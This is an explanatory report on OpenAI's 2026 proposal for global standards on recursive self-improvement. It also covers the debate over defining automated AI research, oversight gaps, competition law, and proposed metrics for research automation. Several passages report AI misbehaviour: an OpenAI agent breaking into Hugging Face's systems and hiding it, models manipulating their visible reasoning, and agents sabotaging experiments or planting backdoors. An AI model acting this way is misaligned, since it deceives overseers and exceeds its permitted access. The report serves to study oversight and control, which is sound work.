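# Proposed global technical standards for recursive self-improvement in AI research

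## Automated AI research and what a technical standard does

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to carry out parts of the research that produces new AI systems, from writing code to choosing what to study. Agents do most of this work. They are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and use tools such as a web browser or a program for running code. The companies that train the most capable ("frontier") models, usually called "developers" or "labs", build these agents and are also their heaviest users. In September 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, proposed international technical standards for such research in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. Judging the proposal requires some understanding of the research and of the term "recursive self-improvement", which people use in several senses.

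### The stages of AI research

Researchers develop new models in a cycle. They pick an idea that might improve models, design an experiment to test it, write the code and assemble the data, run the experiment on a large cluster of chips, and study the results to decide what to try next. In _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, divided this cycle into six stages: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. It listed more than sixty tasks under these stages, such as monitoring a training run and fixing problems that arise. It modelled the list on O*NET, a database of about 1,000 American jobs and their tasks. O*NET is too general to describe AI research in this detail. The first task it lists for computer research scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers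 nearly everything an AI researcher does.

Agents do least at the first stage, choosing ideas. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI sorted its own agents' output by Epoch's six stages, and high-level planning made up a minimal share. But agents can do some of this work. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who is now an independent researcher, showed an agent working to improve the training of a small language model. Critics told him he had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods that tune a model's design automatically. According to Fortune (2026), AutoML mostly tries random or evolutionary variations, whereas an agent can read research papers and form a hypothesis about which change is worth making.

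The best example of AI designing experiments comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It gave agents the unsolved safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and left them to work on it. Two human researchers had made modest progress in about a week. The agents came close to solving the problem in a little over 800 cumulative hours, according to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*, but people had chosen the problem.

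Agents are best suited to the building stage, since most of it is code. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *인간 없어도 AI가 알아서 다 한다?*, a Korean newspaper article of August 2026, reports that OpenAI has also used one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to help with the later training of a lower-tier model, Luna, with people still involved. Agents can run experiments too. OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI researcher's autonomous agents ran 700 experiments in 2 days* describes the work of Karpathy's agent. At the analysis stage, OpenAI used an AI classifier, itself an agent, to review records of other agents' work and judge how often they succeed at the tasks researchers give them.

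People still direct the start and end of the research cycle. OpenAI says that its staff set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a review from RAND, an American policy research organisation, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no disclosed system in the industry that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

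### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI systems contribute to the development of more capable AI systems, which then contribute more. The mathematician Irving John Good described the idea in 1965, arguing that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the phrase to a 2007 chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who had in mind a "seed AI" built to understand and modify itself.

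That picture fits present practice rather badly. In 2026, an agent at a lab mostly helps people there train a different model rather than rewriting itself. Salvaggio (2026), a critic of the term "recursive self-improvement", asks in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* what exactly the "self" is supposed to be.

The companies don't agree on the meaning either. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, reports that some of them count any feedback from AI on model improvement as RSI, while others reserve the term for AI that pursues such improvement fully autonomously. Under the broader definition, RSI is already happening. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the AP that a mild form has gone on for years, because people have long used one generation of models to write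 code for the systems that create the next.

Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark took the second reading in June 2026, when they defined RSI as a system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor" and added that no one had reached that point. In his newsletter the same month, Clark distinguished "maximalist" RSI, the autonomous successor-builder, from "prosaic" RSI, a compounding speed-up in the labs' own productivity. Cunningham records both senses. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) applied the term in a further sense, to models that keep learning in use after their training has ended. This is a property of a product and could exist without any automated research.

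If a standard required developers to report when they begin RSI, the loose meaning of the term would make the reports worthless, because every developer began years ago. Under the strict meaning, no developer would have anything to report until people had left the loop, so the report would come rather late. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that every successive Grok model "is built by the one before it" but that the process was not yet fully automated, so whether his company xAI would have to report depends on the definition. Without a fixed definition, a developer could choose the strict meaning to avoid reporting or the loose one to impress investors. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun, the technology site TechCrunch complained in May 2026 that companies were presenting ordinary coding automation as RSI.

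Even the strict meaning is less precise than it seems. Ajeya Cotra, who writes forecasts of AI progress, distinguishes three milestones in the automation of any field, each of which Cunningham quotes. A field reaches "adequacy" when AI systems could just barely keep producing output if every human left, "parity" when removing the AI systems would slow the work more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise productivity. A lab could reach adequacy well before supremacy, and "AI can do the research without us" would be a fair description of it throughout that period.

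A standard could partly avoid the difficulty of defining "automated AI research" by defining things an outsider could check: which tasks agents perform, how much of each they do, and who approves the result. Epoch offered its task list partly as a common vocabulary for such definitions. It also warned that future systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, which a list based on human jobs would miss.

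### Two worries, and the sceptics' reply

One worry is that AI agents will speed up research, which will produce better models sooner, and those models will make better agents. Safety testing, lawmaking and institutional adjustment would continue at roughly their old pace, so there would be less preparation for each new model than for the one before. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research non-profit, reckoned in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that only "double digits" of top researchers drive the biggest innovations, and that a company with AI of their quality could run thousands or millions of copies. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher, but concedes in the same document that it "cannot assume" safety will keep pace.

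The other worry is the loss of human oversight, which would remain even if the pace of research never changed. As agents take over more steps, people see less of how a result came about. They approve conclusions they could not have reached and eventually can't properly check. OpenAI's September post, which Mint quotes, describes people "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand". One of the main tools against this is to read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Developers expect a model to leave its plans visible there if training doesn't pressure it to hide them. OpenAI's chief scientist reports in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that the company can rely on this method less and less, partly because models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning and partly because they can now do more without writing it out.

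The two worries call for different remedies, because slowing the research would help with the first but might do little for the second if the research remained opaque.

Sceptics answer that the loop is too weak to produce either outcome. Some older arguments for this view now look weaker. In 2025 Ege Erdil, co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, told Transformer that AI was very far from doing even fairly simple software engineering on its own, but OpenAI now describes agents that complete well-defined research tasks of a few days' length under human direction. A better argument is that agents can improve only some kinds of work. Kyunghyang Shinmun reported in August 2026 that researchers at the University of California, Riverside and the Illinois Institute of Technology had reviewed 1,250 papers on self-improvement and found it working only where a machine can check the answer, as in coding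 and mathematics. Elsewhere, they warned, a model that grades its own output may reinforce confident but wrong answers. Choosing a research direction is among the hardest parts of research to check in this way.

Computing power also limits automated research. An agent can propose a thousand experiments in an afternoon, but each needs chips to run on. Pachocki says that meaningful progress in algorithms tends to go with access to more computing power, and OpenAI expects this limit to matter more as other bottlenecks disappear.

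Whether the loop sustains itself depends on how much each gain speeds up research and how much harder the next gain is to achieve. Suppose a new model doubles the rate at which a lab does research. If the next gain of the same size takes twice as much research as the last, it arrives after the same interval. If it takes three times as much, progress slows despite the automation. The intervals shrink only if it takes less than twice as much, and they keep shrinking only if the same is true of each gain after that. Economists call this growing difficulty diminishing returns. In July 2026, researchers at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, examined whether the feedback is strong enough to overcome it.

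Later that year, METR looked inside Anthropic at the company's invitation. It estimated in November that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it saw no sign of a significant bottleneck ahead, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That is hard to reconcile with the view that AI help makes no real difference. It doesn't settle whether the loop can sustain itself, because a one-off doubling of speed would at first look the same as the start of runaway growth. METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, as Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish noted in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly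 Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprinted. Outsiders can't check much of this. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, shortly before the company's stock market listing.

### What a technical standard is

A technical standard is an agreed specification of how to measure, test or report something. It lets two parties who have never met compare their results. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and many standards are never made binding.

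Several kinds of organization write technical standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission run a joint committee on AI, Subcommittee 42, in which OpenAI takes part. National bodies, such as the British Standards Institution, send delegates to such committees and publish their own standards. Industry groups often move first. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes one such group, Appia, as aiming to make developers' safety practices work across companies, jurisdictions and suppliers. OpenAI has also promised a voluntary effort with other frontier labs "with or without government support".

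Safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), a Greek summary of OpenAI's proposal, lists others, including institutes in Canada and Kenya. It also mentions the international network for AI measurement that CAISI set up in 2024.

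Measuring something, setting a threshold for it and enforcing that threshold are separate tasks, but people debating AI standards often conflate them. With factory noise, for example, engineers can agree where to put the microphone and how long to record, so that any two inspectors get the same reading. But they have no special standing to decide how loud a factory may be at night, because that is a decision about sleep and jobs. Enforcement depends on who has the power to shut down a factory that is too loud.

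Epoch AI's list includes a rough measure of automated research, which rates each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works with little or no human involvement). At level 4, AI completes most of the task and a human supervises and approves. Epoch AI calls the ratings "quite subjective", so two labs with identical practices might well score themselves differently. A threshold would add a rule to the scale, such as requiring people to examine the work before it continues once agents reach level 4 at deciding what to study. Better measurement would not show that 4 is the right number. Enforcing the threshold would be a further step. Pachocki wants "widely mandated safety bars" for continued development and names outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies as possible enforcers. OpenAI's September proposal stops well short of that, leaving each government to decide whether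 and how to put the standards into law. It would not automatically create any licensing duty, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*.

Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting by the labs on how much of their research AI performs, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much AI-generated ideas contribute to improvements. If a standard set a threshold for any of these, nobody outside the labs could currently tell whether it had been crossed.

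The effect of a threshold also depends on what it applies to. In August 2026 OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its model Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities, and confined work on the model to more secure research environments. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. Increased use for other models offset about 85% of that drop, so the total hardly changed. OpenAI cautiously interprets this as researchers shifting their work to models the new rules didn't cover. If that is right, a threshold meant to slow automated research would have to apply to the research itself, whichever model does it.

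## OpenAI's proposal of September 2026 for international standards

On 21 September 2026, OpenAI published a proposal for the US government to lead other countries in developing "global technical standards for frontier AI, including for RSI" (quoted in Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI calls on US to lead efforts for global frontier AI standards*). The proposal covers both frontier models and the automated research that produces them. It was published two days before OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to brief the UN Security Council and three days before the White House was to host the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*, linked the release to talks between the United States and China.

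OpenAI says that nobody is doing fully autonomous recursive self-improvement today and that nobody should until it is safe. BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI's post as saying that the decision to proceed must also depend on "informed democratic choices" and on keeping human control. The post puts building an automated AI researcher first among the company's goals, together with "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop". OpenAI therefore intends to keep automating its research and is asking for rules to govern that work.

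### Three problems

OpenAI's first reason for international standards is that national rules are diverging. Countries differ in how they evaluate models, what they require companies to report and what they count as an incident. Suppose an agent at an American lab breaks into a server in Germany during a test and copies nothing. One government might count this as a reportable incident and another as a failed test. Their incident totals would then differ even if both counted honestly, and neither could use the other's figures to judge whether the lab was becoming safer.

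The next problem is collective action. A precaution puts the country or company that takes it at a disadvantage, while everyone shares the benefit. OpenAI gave its own example in *People must remain in control of the future*, a post of 30 November. In September it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", without knowing whether other labs were following comparable standards.

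The September proposal is a reasonable approach if each lab would hold back provided the others did. Comparable measurements might then be enough, because each lab could see that its rivals were holding back. The proposal offers little if each lab would race whatever the others did, because the standards would be voluntary by default and the measurements would only show that the labs were racing.

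OpenAI also points to uneven technical capacity. Few countries have people who can build a frontier model or test one properly, and a government without them has to trust figures from the developer or another government. OpenAI thinks these problems affect both closed models and open ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In a summary quoted by BusinessToday, OpenAI says standards could supply "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" and agreed minimums for how rigorous safeguards should be.

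### Joining national and international standards

The proposed mechanism relies mostly on existing institutions. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI would build on the AI safety institutes of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. CAISI and national industry bodies would run the standard-setting process, consulting developers of open and closed models, academics and independent experts. The resulting standards should not favour any company, country or business model. OpenAI does not specify how these groups would reach decisions, or what would happen if CAISI and another country's institute disagreed.

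OpenAI also refers to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which several of these institutes already work together. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and later dropped "safety" from its name. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China was not a founding member and is also missing from OpenAI's list of institutes. A standard from this group would apply to Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI only if they or the Chinese government chose to adopt it. This is a serious gap because the standard is meant to address a collective action problem.

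The network's most relevant work so far is joint testing. Several institutes run the same tests on the same model and compare their results, which shows how much of a difference in scores comes from the testers' methods. The first exercise, in 2024, used Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released openly. Joint testing is useful practice for comparing capability scores, but less useful for assessing automated research. An institute can run a finished model on its own computers, but to assess a company's research it would need internal records that the network has no power to demand.

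Constantin reports that OpenAI compares its plan to aviation and financial stability, where countries share technical standards without giving up national authority. Banking is the closer match. The Basel Committee, in which central banks and bank supervisors agree on matters such as how much capital a bank should hold, has no legal force and relies on each country to turn its standards into rules. National supervisors can then restrict the business of a bank that holds too little capital. OpenAI's plan similarly calls for international standards but leaves national rules and supervision to each government. The United States has no equivalent authority over frontier AI, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article that argues for one.

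OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation partly to turn general standards into lists that assessors can work through. The foundation is hosted by the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. It plans to write open specifications with practical criteria that third parties can use to check whether a company conforms to international standards. OpenAI has set out what a good outside assessment of a model should disclose: the system tested, its access to tools, the methods used to draw out its capabilities, the resources available and the checks on the result. An assessor of automated research would need a different list, because they would be assessing how a company works. That changes from week to week, and outsiders can't repeat the work to see if they get the same result.

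### What the standards would cover

The post lists three areas for standards. According to Constantin, whose news report is the most detailed, these are subjects for future work rather than specifications.

The first area is measurement. OpenAI wants common measures of "RSI-relevant progress" and of how much autonomous research happens inside a company. These are separate quantities, since a lab could hand most of its work to agents and still move no faster. OpenAI doesn't name a unit for either, and the choice would greatly affect the results. If agents ran 900 of a lab's 1,000 experiments in a month but people chose all 1,000, automation would be 90% measured by experiments run and zero measured by decisions about what to study. OpenAI also doesn't say who would verify the figures.

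On human oversight, the standards would identify which automated research processes should trigger immediate human review. The trigger would depend on the process rather than on the model's test scores. OpenAI doesn't specify which processes would qualify or who would review them, and the proposal's effect would depend heavily on whether the reviewers were the researchers who launched the agents, a separate team in the same company or outsiders. It also doesn't specify whether the research would stop during the review or whether the reviewers could end it. Letting agents continue during the review would disrupt a lab's work much less, but it would also do much less to limit any harm the agents were causing.

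The third area is incidents, which developers would classify, track and report under common severity levels. NDTV Profit also mentions shared reporting thresholds. OpenAI does not specify how many severity levels there would be, how to tell them apart, when reports would be due or who would receive them.

OpenAI had its own framework to offer as a starting point, which it had released on 16 September with six reports of misbehaviour by its models. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI's researchers report possible cases to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. Varghese's *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* describes a "Large Investigation" track for complex cases, particularly those that involve third parties. OpenAI said it would have used this track for its best-known incident,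 in which an OpenAI agent under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide what it had done.

This track sorts incidents by how much investigation they need, not by how severe they are. A simple accident could do great harm but need little investigation. OpenAI acknowledges that its disclosure criteria need to be more objective and wants to develop them with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators. There is a good case for doing so, because Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI had all reported similar incidents months after they happened, according to the Indian Express, and OpenAI said that no industry-wide framework specified what developers should disclose.

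OpenAI used the Hugging Face break-in to illustrate the dangers of RSI, but said that the break-in was not a direct result of RSI. Under a standard that required developers to report only incidents that arose from automated research, they could have left this one out.

Outside these three areas, OpenAI calls for secure channels through which governments and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, can share information about vulnerabilities and threats. The proposal leaves open who would run the channels and which operators could join. The role of the labs is also unclear, although a lab would often be the first to know that a new model could find such vulnerabilities. This part of the proposal has the least to do with RSI, because operators would need the warnings just as much if people had done all the research behind the model.

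### How OpenAI arrived at the proposal

OpenAI's ideas about international governance changed several times during 2026. In May the company proposed a global body that would include China. Its June blueprint for federal law gave CAISI the job of measuring RSI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic governance of frontier AI*. In July Altman called for a forum led by the United States. The September proposal combined American leadership with CAISI as the technical centre, and OpenAI no longer named China as a partner.

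The closest forerunner, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), appeared twelve days earlier. In it, Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company would seek mandatory national safety requirements in the United States, based on what models can do. He endorsed four California bills, some of which OpenAI had previously declined to support, and attributed the change to a recent jump in capabilities. Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) described the new position as a reversal.

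Lehane also went further on international standards than the later post did. He wanted countries to agree on "when and how development should slow or stop", even if that held back models' capabilities. He wrote that a lab that could not meet a safety bar without slowing down should put the safety bar first. None of the three areas in the 21 September post is a standard for slowing or stopping development. The closest is the trigger for human review, but a review can end with permission to continue.

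OpenAI may have started with measurements because governments can agree on them sooner than on stopping points. A less charitable explanation is that OpenAI removed the commitment that would have burdened it most. The first explanation fits somewhat better with OpenAI's return to thresholds in November, when it proposed limits on capability. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that the November proposal left open how to enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

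### Responses up to December 2026

OpenAI appealed to the US government partly on grounds of national advantage. Asianet Newsable quotes its argument that the United States was "well positioned to lead" and might watch a "fragmented, uneven, and conflict-ridden system take hold" if it held back. President Donald Trump had already called warnings about AI "hoaxes", and Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* quotes his post that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

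The administration did accept voluntary promises. On 29 September six AI and chip companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House, which Common Dreams describes as non-binding. Because the agreement involved only companies and one government, it did nothing to align national rules. In late November Trump still opposed broad restrictions on AI development, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. By then the Democrats had won sweeping victories in the midterm elections, and some lawmakers were discussing a Senate committee devoted to AI policy. The September proposal could still go ahead, since a president who dislikes restrictions might tolerate voluntary measurement, and CAISI could begin the technical work without a new law. But other countries have less reason to follow the United States if its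 president thinks the danger is imaginary.

Other governments seem to have said little in public about the post itself. InfoCom reported in September that there was still no consensus even on basic standards for independent evaluation, which the proposal's more ambitious parts would depend on.

OpenAI had support from other developers for common standards before it published the post. It said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a joint standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had called in July for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful systems before their release. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American brokers.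 Federal law requires most brokers to join it, and a government agency supervises it. A voluntary AI body would have neither compulsory membership nor government supervision, so a company that disliked its findings could leave.

Anthropic also wanted legislation. Truthout reports that the company drafted a bill that would have independent evaluators, working under the Commerce Department, determine whether a model was dangerous enough for the government to halt it. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, rejected the case for alarm, telling a conference in September that predictions of AI destroying humanity were "not grounded on science".

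### Self-interest and competition law

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, made the sharpest criticism from within the industry. On 13 September he accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but wrote that "the dispute is over who writes them" and whose interests they protect.

A standard could protect the leaders in several ways. Record-keeping and outside assessments cost a small developer a larger share of its budget. A measure based on data that OpenAI already collects would be easy for OpenAI to report but expensive for a company that organises its research differently. An agreement to slow down could also preserve the existing ranking if it let the leaders keep what they had already built and stopped others from catching up.

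Lehane had addressed part of this in the 9 September post. He wrote that frontier requirements should apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems, and should not become a way to restrict open models. He also argued that the labs already set most of their own rules, so public standards and independent verification would take power away from them. This is a good reply on cost, since a start-up far from the frontier would have no compliance costs, but it doesn't answer Gomez's complaint about who writes the rules. A company exempt today may come under the rules after its next successful model, and by then others will have chosen the measures. OpenAI's promise to consult widely would be more convincing if it gave smaller developers a vote.

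Some critics instead suspect that the companies will write rules too weak to restrain themselves. Common Dreams cites reports that Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, had committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over ten years, about 80% of it non-cancellable. Such commitments give a company a strong reason to avoid any pause. Truthout raises a related concern that the labs might pay the evaluators' salaries under Anthropic's draft bill.

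Both suspicions are hard to test because OpenAI's proposal leaves details blank. Its severity scale has no levels yet, so it can't favour anyone. Any bias will enter when a committee fills in the numbers, and safety committees can be biased too. In the 1980s, American makers of steel electrical conduit recruited new members to a fire-safety association, paid their costs and had them vote down a rule that would have allowed plastic conduit. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused to shield the steel conduit makers from antitrust liability.

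Competition law also limits what rival companies may agree among themselves. US antitrust law generally lets them agree on how to measure something. An agreement to produce less, or to develop more slowly, is legally much riskier, and good motives may not make it lawful. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court did not accept public safety as a justification for suppressing competition. European law poses a similar risk. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required.

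The 21 September proposal is fairly safe from this objection because it contains no agreement to hold back. Rivals who exchanged detailed figures on the speed of their research could still get into trouble, since the figures reveal when a competitor's next model is likely to arrive. They could reduce that risk by sending the figures to a safety institute that would publish only totals or ratings.

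Lehane's earlier version carries more antitrust risk. He wanted standards for slowing or stopping, and he wanted the labs to start on voluntary standards without waiting for the government. A voluntary pact among the leading labs to slow down would combine the two, and it is the arrangement most likely to attract a lawsuit. Encouragement from officials would not normally protect the companies, but Congress could exempt a specific agreement from antitrust law or impose the limit itself. American law also gives rivals wide freedom to lobby together for such a statute. Until one exists, each lab can decide to pause on its own, as OpenAI did in September.

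## Fourteen proposed metrics for research automation

OpenAI's proposal calls for common measures of automated research but names none. Six months earlier, in March 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan, Padarath and colleagues, had proposed fourteen metrics, the most detailed public attempt so far. The team was based mostly at GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy. They thought the existing evidence, mainly benchmark scores, showed how well models do on test tasks, but not how much research AI agents do at a company or the consequences.

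### Automation, progress and the oversight gap

The metrics rest on a simple model in which a change in the extent of automation can affect how fast AI progresses and how far human oversight falls short of what the research needs. Chan and colleagues call this shortfall the oversight gap.

The metrics are meant to show which research speeds up as well as by how much. Several compare capabilities research with safety research, because if agents help more with making models capable than with making them safe, new dangers could arrive before the defences against them. Safety research may be harder to speed up because its results are harder to measure. For example, a model that has learned to hide its misbehaviour can look the same as one that has stopped misbehaving.

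They define oversight of research as the extent to which people understand the research and exercise informed control over it, for example by checking agents' code for errors. Oversight demand is how much oversight the research needs. Oversight capacity is how much the lab's people and tools could provide, and oversight achieved is how much they do provide. The gap is oversight demand minus oversight achieved.

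The subtraction leaves out capacity because a lab may have capacity it doesn't use. Suppose a lab's agents produce 400 code changes a week that need careful review, and its engineers have time to review 500 but review only 200 because they are rushing to finish a model. The gap is 200 changes, and hiring more reviewers would not close it. If the agents' output then doubles to 800, the engineers would leave 300 changes unreviewed even if they used all their time. The lab would then need more reviewers, better tools or fewer changes.

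In practice, nobody can count oversight demand exactly, because people disagree about how much speed and money to give up for more oversight. Chan and colleagues therefore track only whether it rises or falls, so they can't express the gap as a single number that labs could compare.

Automation could widen or narrow the gap. Agents leave detailed logs, and a lab can monitor them continuously, which human employees would hardly accept. They could also take over routine work and free researchers to check results, although the researchers might spend the time making models more capable instead. But agents produce far more work to check, and some of it may be hard to understand. Researchers who no longer write code or run experiments may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes, and a lab that relies on agents may employ fewer researchers.

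### The metrics

The table lists the fourteen metrics, with Chan and colleagues' ratings of how feasible each would be to collect and how sensitive the results would be. "Extent" means the extent of automation, and "progress" means the pace of AI progress.

| No. | Metric | What a lab or tester would record | Bears on | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scores on AI research tasks | How well AI does at tasks such as replicating papers or picking ideas to test | Extent, progress | High | Low |
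| 2 | Comparison trials | Results of AI-only, human-only and mixed teams | Extent, progress, oversight demand | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| 3 | Oversight red-teaming | Share of planted sabotage that a lab's checks catch | Oversight capacity | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| 4 | Misalignment evaluations | How readily models deceive, cheat or sabotage in tests | Oversight demand | High | Low to moderate |
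| 5 | Computing efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing needed to reach a given score | Extent, progress | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| 6 | Staff views | Researchers' estimates of their AI use and productivity gains | Extent, progress, oversight capacity | High | Low |
| 7 | AI use in high-stakes decisions | What AI contributed to major decisions, and who checked it | Extent, oversight achieved, oversight demand | Low to moderate | High |
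| 8 | Researchers' time | Time spent on each activity, from tracking software | Extent, oversight achieved | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| 9 | Oversight effectiveness retrospectives | Defects in AI-generated work, by level of review | Oversight achieved, oversight demand | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| 10 | Subversion incidents | Number and severity of AI attempts to undermine real research | Oversight demand | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
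| 11 | Headcount and performance | Number and seniority of researchers, and the spread in their performance | Extent, progress, oversight capacity, oversight achieved | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| 12 | Distribution of computing | Computing used for training, experiments, internal agents and customers | Extent | Moderate to high | High |
| 13 | Capital share | Computing as a percentage of research spending | Extent | High | Moderate |
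| 14 | Permission lists | Actions open to agents, and the approval each action needs | Extent, oversight demand | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

The four metrics hardest to collect all concern oversight. None of the four that relate to how much oversight is achieved gets the top rating for feasibility. A standard that began with the metrics easiest for labs to report would produce many figures on how much agents do but few on whether anyone checks their work.

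Many of the metrics also record automation only after it has happened. Test scores can give earlier warning, but it is hard to use them to predict how much work agents will do in a real lab.

### Trials and surveys

A comparison trial measures how AI systems alone, people alone and mixed teams with fixed rules about who does what perform on research tasks. If AI alone does best, there is more scope for automating that kind of task. If the mixed teams do best, people still add something, but what they add depends on the rules. If people mostly supervise, a better result means that supervision improved the work, but if people and agents divide the tasks between them, the result doesn't measure the effect of supervision.

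Such trials are expensive because they need skilled researchers, though they cost much less where someone has already measured human performance. The choice of tasks can largely decide the outcome, because well-defined tasks that can run in parallel favour AI alone, while long and ambiguous ones favour mixed teams. Trials from different years are also hard to compare because the human participants differ in skill. The human-only group is becoming hard to recruit. METR changed the design of its trials with programmers in February 2026, after a growing number were unwilling to work without AI. If the people who expect the most help from AI stay away, the trial will understate how much AI helps.

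Trials are still much better evidence than asking people. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools and is out of date, but the size of the misjudgement is a good reason to be wary of the staff surveys in metric 6.

For high-stakes decisions, Chan and colleagues propose a survey, because there is no obvious test. Staff would fill it in whenever the lab decided to launch a large training run, divide computing power among teams or release a model. They would record whether AI had supplied the options, the supporting analysis, the written case or a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged. They would also record how they had overseen the AI. A lab could add these questions to the forms managers already complete when approving a training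 run.

This survey could detect a shift in control that a record of approvals would miss. A manager who picks one of three plans written by an agent has formally made the decision, but the agent chose the options. However, the answers depend on personal judgement, and researchers may play down AI's part to protect their reputations. Heavy AI involvement also doesn't show that research is going faster, since the decisions may be bad.

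### Errors and sabotage

In an oversight effectiveness retrospective, a lab examines a random sample of agents' finished work, such as code changes, analyses of experiments and logs of monitored training runs. For each item, it records the kind of human review, how much AI helped with that review, any defects found so far, how serious they were and when they were found. If defects become more common while the level of review stays the same, agents' work needs more oversight than it did before. If defects accumulate only in changes that engineers skimmed, those changes needed closer review.

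The lab can count only the defects it finds, so it can improve its figures by looking less carefully. Checks designed to catch human mistakes may also miss the kinds that agents make. Comparisons between companies are harder still, because "human review" could mean a quick look at one lab and a detailed audit at another. Engineers can usually agree on what counts as a bug, but researchers can reasonably disagree about whether a paper is flawed. When people and agents both contribute to a piece of work, the lab also has to know which parts came from the agents. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has proposed a standard for labelling AI-generated code.

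Subversion incidents are attempts by AI systems to undermine real research, for instance by sabotaging an experiment, hiding a backdoor in code or manipulating a test result. The lab would record what the agent attempted, on which task and with how much autonomy, and how it was detected. It would also assess the damage the attempt caused or could have caused, and whether the agent was pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. Failed attempts count because a rise in their number means more oversight is needed. Labs would need a shared severity scale to compare their totals.

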